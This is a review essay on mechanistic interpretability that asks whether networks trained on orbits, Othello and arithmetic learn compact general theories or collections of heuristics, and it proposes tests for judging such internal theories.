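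The orbit model's training data makes its failure less surprising. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. A model that had learned Kepler's ellipses would predict these orbits as well as one that had learned Newton's law, just as plain addition works as well as modular addition when every sum is below 97. The experiment is good evidence that the model did not use Newton's law to learn about forces, but it doesn't rule out that the model had learned a different general theory of orbits.

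### Three changes that produce Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that one reason for the failure was the way the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. Every token starts training with a random vector, so the model has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the coordinates from the published model's token vectors and got an R² of only about 0.86. In the model's coordinates, a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. They argue that a model can't learn a force that depends on distance without representing positions accurately.

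This is probably part of the explanation, but the probe covers only the token vectors. The model predicted positions so precisely that it almost certainly recovered much of the missing detail in later layers, perhaps in nonlinear form. Liu and colleagues accept that the map might be nonlinear.

Smaller networks trained on simple waves showed what a good map requires. If V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens, the map's error was approximately

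1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2.

Liu and colleagues then stopped using bins and gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first this made long forecasts worse, because each small error carried into the next prediction until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the networks to tolerate such errors. With suitable noise, these networks beat the best networks that used bins at every amount of data tested.

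These networks still didn't find Newton's law when they were given 100 earlier positions. They represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998 for quantities such as its length and width, but the R² for the force was only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

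Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give both location and velocity. If a is the acceleration due to gravity and Δt the time between observations, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a · Δt².

In Liu and colleagues' units, a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1 towards the sun, and Δt is 0.2. If its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0), the formula gives (0.980, 0.199) as the next position, which is correct to three decimal places.

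However, the two-position network also depends on the sun having the same mass in every system, a simplification Liu and colleagues made. Two positions don't reveal how strongly a sun pulls, so a network would need at least three for Vafa and colleagues' data, where the suns' masses varied. The network's success shows that a transformer can arrive at a force-based solution, but on an easier problem than the one on which the original model failed.

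### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it is meant to measure

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to testing a model by fine-tuning it, because fine-tuning changes the weights and may erase knowledge that was there before. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe on the frozen model. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned model and 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs. Fine-tuning had weakened the model's representations of speed and distance but left that of mass intact.

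Their explanation is that the fine-tuning data contained only one solar mass, so the model could reduce its error with shortcuts that work only for that mass. That explanation fits the test on our own solar system, but in the symbolic regression experiment Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their model on thousands of systems with suns of different masses.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that simulated supernovas poorly. A linear probe for the energy had an average error of 140%, but full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the networks learned the task from the new data.

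The linear probe has its own weakness. Rearranging the formula for the next position gives

a ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt².

If a network represents these three positions linearly, a probe can obtain the acceleration by adding and subtracting them, even if the network found the next position by continuing an ellipse. The same applies to Liu and colleagues' probes for the components of the force, although the contrast between their two kinds of network is more informative than either score alone. Internò and colleagues used symbolic regression on their probe's predictions and found a 1/r² term, but also a leftover term that depends on distance and mass.

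The findings are compatible. The original model probably contained enough information to calculate forces, but did not rely on it when learning about forces from examples. The second point matters more to anyone who wants to use a model on new problems.

A law also concerns how states change, which a probe for the current state doesn't measure. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, make this point with systems that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum. These systems encode each observation as an internal state z and learn a function f that predicts how an action a changes it. If f is faithful to the real dynamics, then

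f(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁,

where zₜ₊₁ is the encoding of what actually happens next. When the researchers added noise to correct dynamics, probes still read the current state perfectly, but the predictions and the machine's performance got worse.

Trained systems could perform well even when their predictions went wrong within a few steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider took one system, TD-MPC2, removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with its predicted states alone. The versions trained on images then did much worse on two of the three machines, because the removed parts had been compensating for a poor model of the dynamics.

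### What the constraints imply for general models

Some of the changes that helped Liu and colleagues apply more widely than others. Continuous inputs and noise are useful for many kinds of measurement. Choosing a window of two positions, however, requires knowing that Newtonian motion depends only on the present position and velocity. Researchers looking for an unknown law wouldn't know which window to choose, and language models need long contexts.

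The networks with long contexts also made more accurate forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Training for prediction would therefore tend to favour Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. Christensen and colleagues saw a similar effect in their artificial languages, where only the transformer with a short context window formed a reusable state.

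A general model might instead need data on which the alternatives to Newton's law fail, such as the orbits of planets that pull strongly on one another. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model that uses Newton's law would predict much better in situations far outside its training data, but they don't test this.

### Othello: a board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change to the player's color.

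In 2022 Kenneth Li and others trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it the rules or the board. According to Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), nonlinear probes could read the contents of the squares from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. Linear probes did badly until 2023, when Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled the discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer. Changing the activations along the probes' directions also changed which moves the network predicted, so the network was using its internal representation of the board.

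*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a move's legality depends on discs across the entire board, not on any simple feature of the previous move. Tracking the board would therefore help a network predict legal moves, but the probes don't show how the network computes the board's state or chooses a legal move.

### Local rules for separate squares

Later work found that much of this computation consists of narrow rules. For example, one neuron in an early layer roughly implements the rule that if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should be marked as the opponent's. The rule is often right, but it doesn't check all the conditions for flipping discs. If A4 was legal only because of discs in another direction, the discs on B4 and C4 may not have changed sides, and other neurons have to correct the result.

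Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how common such neurons are. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the board, using at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. In layer 5, the trees predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. A typical neuron might respond when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the player's own, which makes C0 a legal move along that diagonal.

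Replacing these neurons with the predictions of their trees left the network's accuracy high, whereas removing them greatly reduced it. In a more specific test, Singh and colleagues removed the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal. For squares outside the central 16, the square's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions with that pattern, but in only 7.9% of positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. The neurons evidently do what their trees describe, but in most positions something else keeps the legal move's probability from falling that far. One candidate is the circuits Maar (2025) found, which pass changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow local rules.

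A person can state the rule for legal moves in Othello once, for all squares and directions, but Othello-GPT seems to store many versions of it for particular squares and lines. Its representation of the board is fairly compact, but a description of how it computes and uses that representation is much longer.

### Recent tests of the board representation

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on two versions of Othello at once. One variant flips only the outermost trapped discs, another removes trapped discs, and a third keeps the normal rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

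The networks used much the same board representation for both games. A probe trained on one game could change the network's representation of the board in the other game nearly as well as that game's own probe. For the scrambled version, the two sets of probe directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.03 before alignment and 0.98 after a single rotation, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. Applying a rotation to activations from normal games at any layer but the last made the network predict the corresponding moves in the scrambled game almost perfectly. This is strong evidence that the representation is abstract and reusable.

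Yuan and Søgaard retrained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. When trained on all the artificial games, the models made illegal next moves less than 0.1% of the time. Their internal representations were also very similar after alignment, which Yuan and Søgaard take as stronger evidence that the models represent the board than earlier probes gave. But similar representations don't show that the models learned the right rules, because they could have learned the same heuristics.

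When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. If the second move were as reliable as the first, the rate would be at most about 0.2%. The artificial games consist of random legal moves, so a model's own first move shouldn't lead to unusual positions. The higher rate suggests that the models don't simply update a correct board and apply the rules again.

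Vafa and colleagues' probe gave similarly mixed results. Their pretrained transformer chose legal moves 99.9% of the time, but it was no better than an untrained one at giving the same label to two games that had reached the same board. It tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, a distinction that matters less for predicting the next token. When the researchers fine-tuned another pretrained network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

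Yet pretraining helped with other questions about the board. After fine-tuning, the pretrained transformer predicted which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. The probe's random labels may partly explain why its results differ from these. A network that represents each square separately can easily learn to count discs, but may struggle to learn arbitrary labels for boards that look alike. This could explain a low score for distinguishing boards, but not why the network gave identical boards different labels.

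### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

Unlike Othello-GPT, which learned only one game, ordinary language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four such models, including GPT-J and Llama 3, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the final position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce most of the effect on the answer.

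Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One in layer 24 fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. If a second neuron made numbers ending in 8 more likely, and a third did the same for numbers from 140 to 165, 158 would be the only number that all three made more likely. It would then be the most likely answer, even though no single neuron had calculated it.

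Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. They counted a neuron as a match if more than 60% of the relevant problems overlapped, so the fit can be loose. About 45% of the important neurons for an operation were specific to it. They conclude that the models use a collection of heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers, and that these heuristics are the main source of correct answers from early in training.

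### Arithmetic on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers. They examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three, the activations for a number a fit a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

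The matrix C maps these nine quantities into the model's activation space. Each circle repeats after T numbers, so the circle with T = 10 represents the last digit.

They propose that the models add by combining angles, much as small networks do in modular addition. For 47 + 38, the angles on the circle with T = 10 are 252 and 288 degrees. They add up to 540, or 180 after a full turn, which is the angle for numbers ending in 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 169.2 and 136.8 degrees, and their sum of 306 is the angle for 85. The number 185 has the same angles as 85 on these circles but a different position on the straight line.

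To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum and inserted the fitted helix for a number from another sum. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the other sum's answer by 7.21 on average. Inserting the real activations raised it by 8.34, and inserting a standard summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations entirely.

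In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for a and b to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert it into a prediction. The evidence is strong for the number representation but weaker for the full algorithm, because a helix for a + b shows that the model has computed the sum but not exactly how.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

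The two studies overlap in their models, so the difference in their conclusions can't come mainly from the choice of model. Part of it comes from the level of description. Suppose the activation of a neuron follows

cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10).

If a neuron's activation is largest when the sum ends in 5 and smallest when it ends in 0, researchers could call the neuron a heuristic for sums that end in 5 or a step in reading the answer from the circle with period T = 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled individual neurons with helices.

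The accounts still disagree about whether the neurons together carry out one general procedure. A perfect version of the angle method would add every pair of numbers correctly, but GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right. Its representation also changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that the helix for smaller numbers doesn't simply continue. But the same type of helix worked almost as well for subtracting 23 as for addition, though it captured less of what the model uses for integer division and for multiplying by 1.5. The most plausible way to combine the accounts is that many partly specialized neurons read a shared representation of numbers, much like the local rules and shared board in Othello.

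Work from 2026 also gives reason not to infer a model's algorithm from tidy geometry. In Llama-3.1-8B, the more regular circles described by Todd, Haklay and colleagues contributed almost nothing on their own, and the model could add nearly as well without the apparent "carry" variable described by Sutter, Yao and colleagues.

### Choosing inputs on which the theories differ

A model that predicts accurately may have learned the true law, a different law that gives the same answers on the inputs the model has seen, or a large enough set of heuristics. To tell which, researchers need inputs on which these three possibilities would lead to different answers.

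| Task | True theory | Alternative | Input that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbits | A force that depends on mass and distance | An ellipse through the earlier positions | A planet that a passing star pulls off course |
| Othello | One rule for all squares and directions | Separate patterns for each square | A move that is legal only through a pattern missing from training |
| Addition | One procedure for all numbers | Rules for certain ranges and digits | Pairs from a range missing from training |

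Harder problems may not show whether a model holds the true law. For example, a model that only fits an ellipse could still forecast an undisturbed orbit further ahead. Changing the problems can also introduce a second difficulty. Llama 3 represents numbers up to about a thousand as single tokens, so a test on larger numbers changes the format as well as the size, and either could cause a failure.

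## Criteria for saying that a model has found an efficient internal theory

Well-chosen inputs can show that a model behaves as if it held the true law, but the model may still store that law in many separate copies. The table turns the four requirements for an internal theory (compactness, use, reuse and correctness on unfamiliar inputs) into six tests. Compactness needs two tests because researchers can make a structure look compact by leaving out part of its description, and because even a short structure may have a shorter alternative. The recovery test checks that the structure isn't an artefact of the method used to find it.

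| Test | Pass condition | Baseline | Typical way of being fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | A second method or training run gives the same structure, or one that researchers can translate into it | The same analysis on an untrained network | Two runs of one method share its biases |
| Total length | Structure, decoder, matching map and unexplained error together take few bits | A plain code with the same error | A powerful decoder or map does the work |
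| Rivals | The structure is shorter than an answer table and a set of heuristics of equal accuracy | The best table and heuristics anyone can build | The rivals are weak |
| Use | Changing the structure changes the answers as predicted, and removing it does damage | Random changes of the same size | The change acts through a path that is normally idle |
| Reuse | An edit estimated in some contexts works in others | Edits taken from unrelated tasks | One shared label triggers many separate mechanisms |
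| Forecast | Researchers say in advance which shifted inputs the model will get right and wrong | A forecast from the model's confidence | The shift is too mild to cause errors |

A claim to have recovered the internal theory of one network should be supported by two methods applied to that network. Additional training runs matter for broader claims about a kind of network. Different runs can produce different algorithms without refuting a claim about either network, as when one transformer adds using the Clock algorithm and another uses the Pizza algorithm.

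The total length is

L(total) = L(structure) + L(decoder) + L(map) + L(error).

The decoder turns the structure into predicted answers, the map matches activations to parts of the theory, and the last term is the number of bits needed to correct the theory's mistakes. Elaborate probes, nonlinear maps and lossy sparse autoencoders can look better than they are if researchers leave out one of these terms.

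Several published standards cover parts of this list. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out axioms for checking an interpretation step by step. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) grades explanations by virtues such as accuracy, precision and simplicity.

### Real patterns and unification

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data digit by digit, even if the pattern has exceptions. Suppose 1,000 binary digits alternate between 0 and 1 except in ten places. A plain list takes 1,000 bits, but the rule and the positions of the exceptions take little more than 100. With 400 exceptions, even the best code for their positions would take about 970 bits, so the pattern would barely shorten the description. By this standard, a model can have a real but imperfect theory.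 However, Dennett's condition concerns only data, so a pattern in a network's activations could meet it without affecting the network's answers.

Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science gives understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, derives several separate gas laws from the mechanics of molecules. Facts are hard to count because they can be divided up in many ways, and in 1981 Philip Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead. A good theory derives many conclusions by using a few patterns repeatedly, which is close to what the reuse test requires of a network. Kitcher added that the patterns must be strict. "It happened because God wanted it" explains nothing because it fits every event, and an unrestricted map between algorithms and networks is uninformative for the same reason.

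### How understanding shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how good an explanation of a model is. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

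Anyone can prove that figure without understanding the network, by running it on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million) and counting the right answers. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight relative to the others by about 3.4.

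The first shortcut uses the network's layout. The network's output is a sum of contributions from a few paths, and Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. They check only the simple sequences and assume the worst possible order. Even shorter proofs avoid checking every set of three numbers by using the fact that much smaller numbers get little attention. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case.

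| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Numbers left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Check simple sequences | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Also use the effect of size on attention | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Making it another sixteen times shorter loses 25 points.

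The last two rows differ only in how the proof groups terms before taking the worst case. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10y and another contributes −10y, where y is 0 or 1, so the sum is always zero. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 1 for the second, and can guarantee only that the sum is at least −10. If the proof first moves the second part's average for each y into the first part, it gets the correct answer, zero.

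Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. But a weak guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. The product of four matrices determines how much attention each number gets, and replacing that product with its single main direction causes little error. When Gross and colleagues instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why small errors don't build up.

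Proof length measures computing steps rather than bits, so it isn't a description length. The method still penalizes the decoder and the map, which add steps, and unexplained error, which loosens the guarantee. It also allows predictions about changed conditions, because one can prove a bound for any input distribution one can specify.

Later work has used such proofs to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converted competing explanations of the same networks into proofs, and its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the standard to the MLP in transformers that use the Pizza algorithm. Earlier researchers had checked what this layer computes by running it on every input, which does not explain how the layer computes it.

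Yip and colleagues found that each neuron works mainly with one frequency and has its own phase φ, and that these phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. With w = 2πk/P as before, the neurons for one frequency together approximate the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

taken over a full turn. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, and the total is largest for the correct answer c. With this account they could bound the layer's error from its weights, without running every pair of numbers. The account also held in 150 more transformers.

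These proofs have not scaled to language models. Researchers have had to write them by hand, but *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could in principle construct them from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from one set of features. On a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the bound was informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim for a more limited guarantee. They take a finding about attention on one input and certify that it holds for all inputs within a bounded distance of that one.

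### Simpler parts and simpler explanations

A proof can grade an explanation once someone has found it. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, published in May, offer a theory of how to search for one. They split the cost of describing a network's function f with an explanation E into two parts:

L(f) = L(E) + L(f | E).

An explanation of a network is judged by its complexity and its faithfulness, which is measured as the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the network. Ordinary minimum description length adds these two terms because real data contain noise. Researchers have a network's exact weights, so Gauderis and colleagues instead fix a tolerance for error and look for the simplest explanation within it. The explanation must also be detailed enough to rebuild each part it covers, which rules out descriptions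 like "a mathematical function" that are true of every part.

Complexity itself has two components. Representation complexity, L(rep), is the cost of stating the parts and how they connect. Interpretation complexity, L(int), is the cost of putting those parts into terms a person understands. A compressive refinement rewrites a model M as a model M′ that has the same function but lower representation complexity, for example by replacing one large matrix with a few simple pieces. By their parsimony criterion, the new model gives an explanation at least as short overall if and only if

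L(rep, M) − L(rep, M′) ≥ L(int, M′) − L(int, M).

If a rewrite shortens the description of the parts by 10,000 bits but the new parts take 12,000 more bits to interpret, the whole explanation becomes 2,000 bits longer.

The criterion is hard to apply because nobody knows how to measure the right-hand side, which depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to parts people tend to find easy, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. If this code ranks models in the same order as people would, every compressive refinement meets the criterion. The mathematics can't establish this assumption about people.

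The theory also has a loophole, because in practice it allows researchers to compare the two models' overall outputs only approximately, without matching every original part. Suppose a network stores all the sums modulo 97 in a table. Rewriting it as the twelve-character rule keeps the function and saves about 62,000 bits, so the rewrite would count as a compressive refinement even though the original network still looks up its answers. Only an intervention on the original network would reveal this, so a short description can't replace the test of use.

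### Orderly and disordered internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows how different two networks with the same outputs can be internally. Its examples come from Picbreeder, a former website where visitors chose pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm varied the small networks that drew them. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so a single picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can draw each neuron's activations as a picture in the same way.

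Kumar and colleagues studied an evolved network that draws a nearly symmetrical skull. They rearranged it into ordinary layers, then trained a second copy from random weights by gradient descent until it drew almost exactly the same skull. In the evolved network, the patterns were symmetrical from the early layers on, and separate neurons handled features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's patterns were irregular and became symmetrical only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes to the trained network distorted the whole picture.

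Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one concept several times, and entangled because changing one concept disturbs others. The trained network also looked disordered when they examined it in a second set of coordinates and when they moved its weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of units. These checks address the possible objection that single neurons are the wrong units and that the order would appear in other coordinates.

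Their evidence about language models is much more limited. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers three times out of three, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned one procedure for counting, or it may just have covered more cases. We can't tell which from behaviour alone. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point more formally.

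Later experiments suggest that gradient descent is only part of the cause. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, replaced its other weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent, which produced partly symmetrical features. Removing neurons that nearly duplicated others also increased order, and shrank one network from 5,477 weights to 343, whereas standard pruning methods did not help. The depth that gave the most orderly results differed between pictures.

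Do and colleagues also point out that the original evidence comes only from pictures that people selected. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) used AI models to choose the pictures instead. In one of the resulting networks, which draws a skull, changing weights had fairly smooth effects on the picture, but no single weight neatly controlled the eyes or mouth. Some order may therefore emerge without human selection.

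The skull experiment provides little evidence about robust generalization, because both networks give the right colour for every pixel and no unfamiliar inputs remain to test. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) looked for a more direct link in *Are UFOs Real?*. While a transformer learned division modulo 97, they trained a small autoencoder to reconstruct the transformer's internal patterns, and penalized the transformer for patterns that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. The best version applied this method to attention patterns and reduced the median time to grok from 98,000 steps to 8,000.

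This is some of the best evidence that pressure towards regular internals can speed up generalization. But limits on rank mostly hindered grokking, so the kind of pressure seems to matter. When Sheppard and colleagues replaced the learning autoencoder in that version with a fixed random one, only one run in eight grokked within the time allowed. The best version also needs a separate slot for every possible input, which would be impossible for language. Like most grokking experiments, this one didn't test the models under changed conditions.

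### The modular-addition transformer as a test case

The small transformers that learn modular addition are the best-understood networks of their kind, so they are a fair trial of the six tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Recovery | Passes: several groups found the same kind of circles, though the algorithm varies with the architecture |
| Total length | Probably passes, once one includes the account of the MLP |
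| Rivals | Beats the answer table, but nobody has built an equally accurate set of heuristics |
| Use | Passes: deleting the key frequencies ruins the answers, and deleting the rest does no harm |
| Reuse | Largely untested, because each network learned one task in one format |
| Forecast | Largely untested, because the test pairs were a random sample |

Even a short rule can fail the length test once the map from the rule to the network is counted. The network that Yip and colleagues studied adds modulo 59, and a table of all its answers takes about 20,500 bits. The rule is tiny, but the map must also locate it in a layer of 512 neurons. If the network used five frequencies, the map would need ten directions, each with 512 numbers. At eight bits per number, the directions alone would take about 41,000 bits, twice as many as the table.

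Yip and colleagues' account makes the map much shorter, because each neuron needs only a frequency, a phase and a strength. With three bits for the frequency and eight each for the phase and strength, describing the layer takes about 9,700 bits. This rough calculation leaves out the unexplained error, which is probably small, since a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in most neurons' inputs. A larger modulus would make the test easier to pass, because the table grows with the square of the modulus.

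A nearly correct theory can fail the forecast test. Researchers using the simple Pizza formula might predict mistakes on pairs of nearly opposite numbers. Yip and colleagues found that the network compensates by also using twice each key frequency, so this forecast would have been too pessimistic. For a proper test, researchers would train a network only on pairs whose sum is below the modulus. They would then examine its weights and predict which of the remaining pairs it will get right, before running it on any of them.

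### Two objections

One could object that this standard is stricter than the one we apply to people. Teachers judge whether a pupil understands addition by giving her new problems, asking for explanations and looking at her mistakes, without looking inside her head. Sheppard and colleagues compare two students with the same exam score, only one of whom can explain the answers to others. Classmates would probably think that student understands better, but the other may understand just as well. Sheppard and colleagues similarly warn that a representation isn't bad just because it is hard to interpret.

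Teachers already use tests much like the reuse and forecast tests. The others are stricter because they test a claim about what is inside the model, and they aren't needed to show only that a model adds reliably. Exams are also weaker evidence about a model, which may have met nearly every type of exam question in training, than about a pupil, who has seen a few thousand sums. Many people who can multiply would fail the full list, because they know 7 × 8 by heart.

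The other objection, that a robust solution need not be compact, is correct. A complete table of sums modulo 97 gives the right answer for every pair of numbers. Networks that spread the circle algorithm over nearly all their neurons still generalized well. Kumar and colleagues accept that a fractured model can cover a domain perfectly.

A table for addition modulo one million would have a trillion entries and take about 2.5 terabytes, and a model that had seen only a small share of the pairs could not fill in the rest without some rule. Compactness is therefore most useful as evidence about how a model will handle untested inputs. When researchers can run every input, as Gross and colleagues did, they can establish robustness without finding a theory. They can't do this for language, and if a model's success there depends on thousands of separate mechanisms, they have to check each one under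 the changed conditions.
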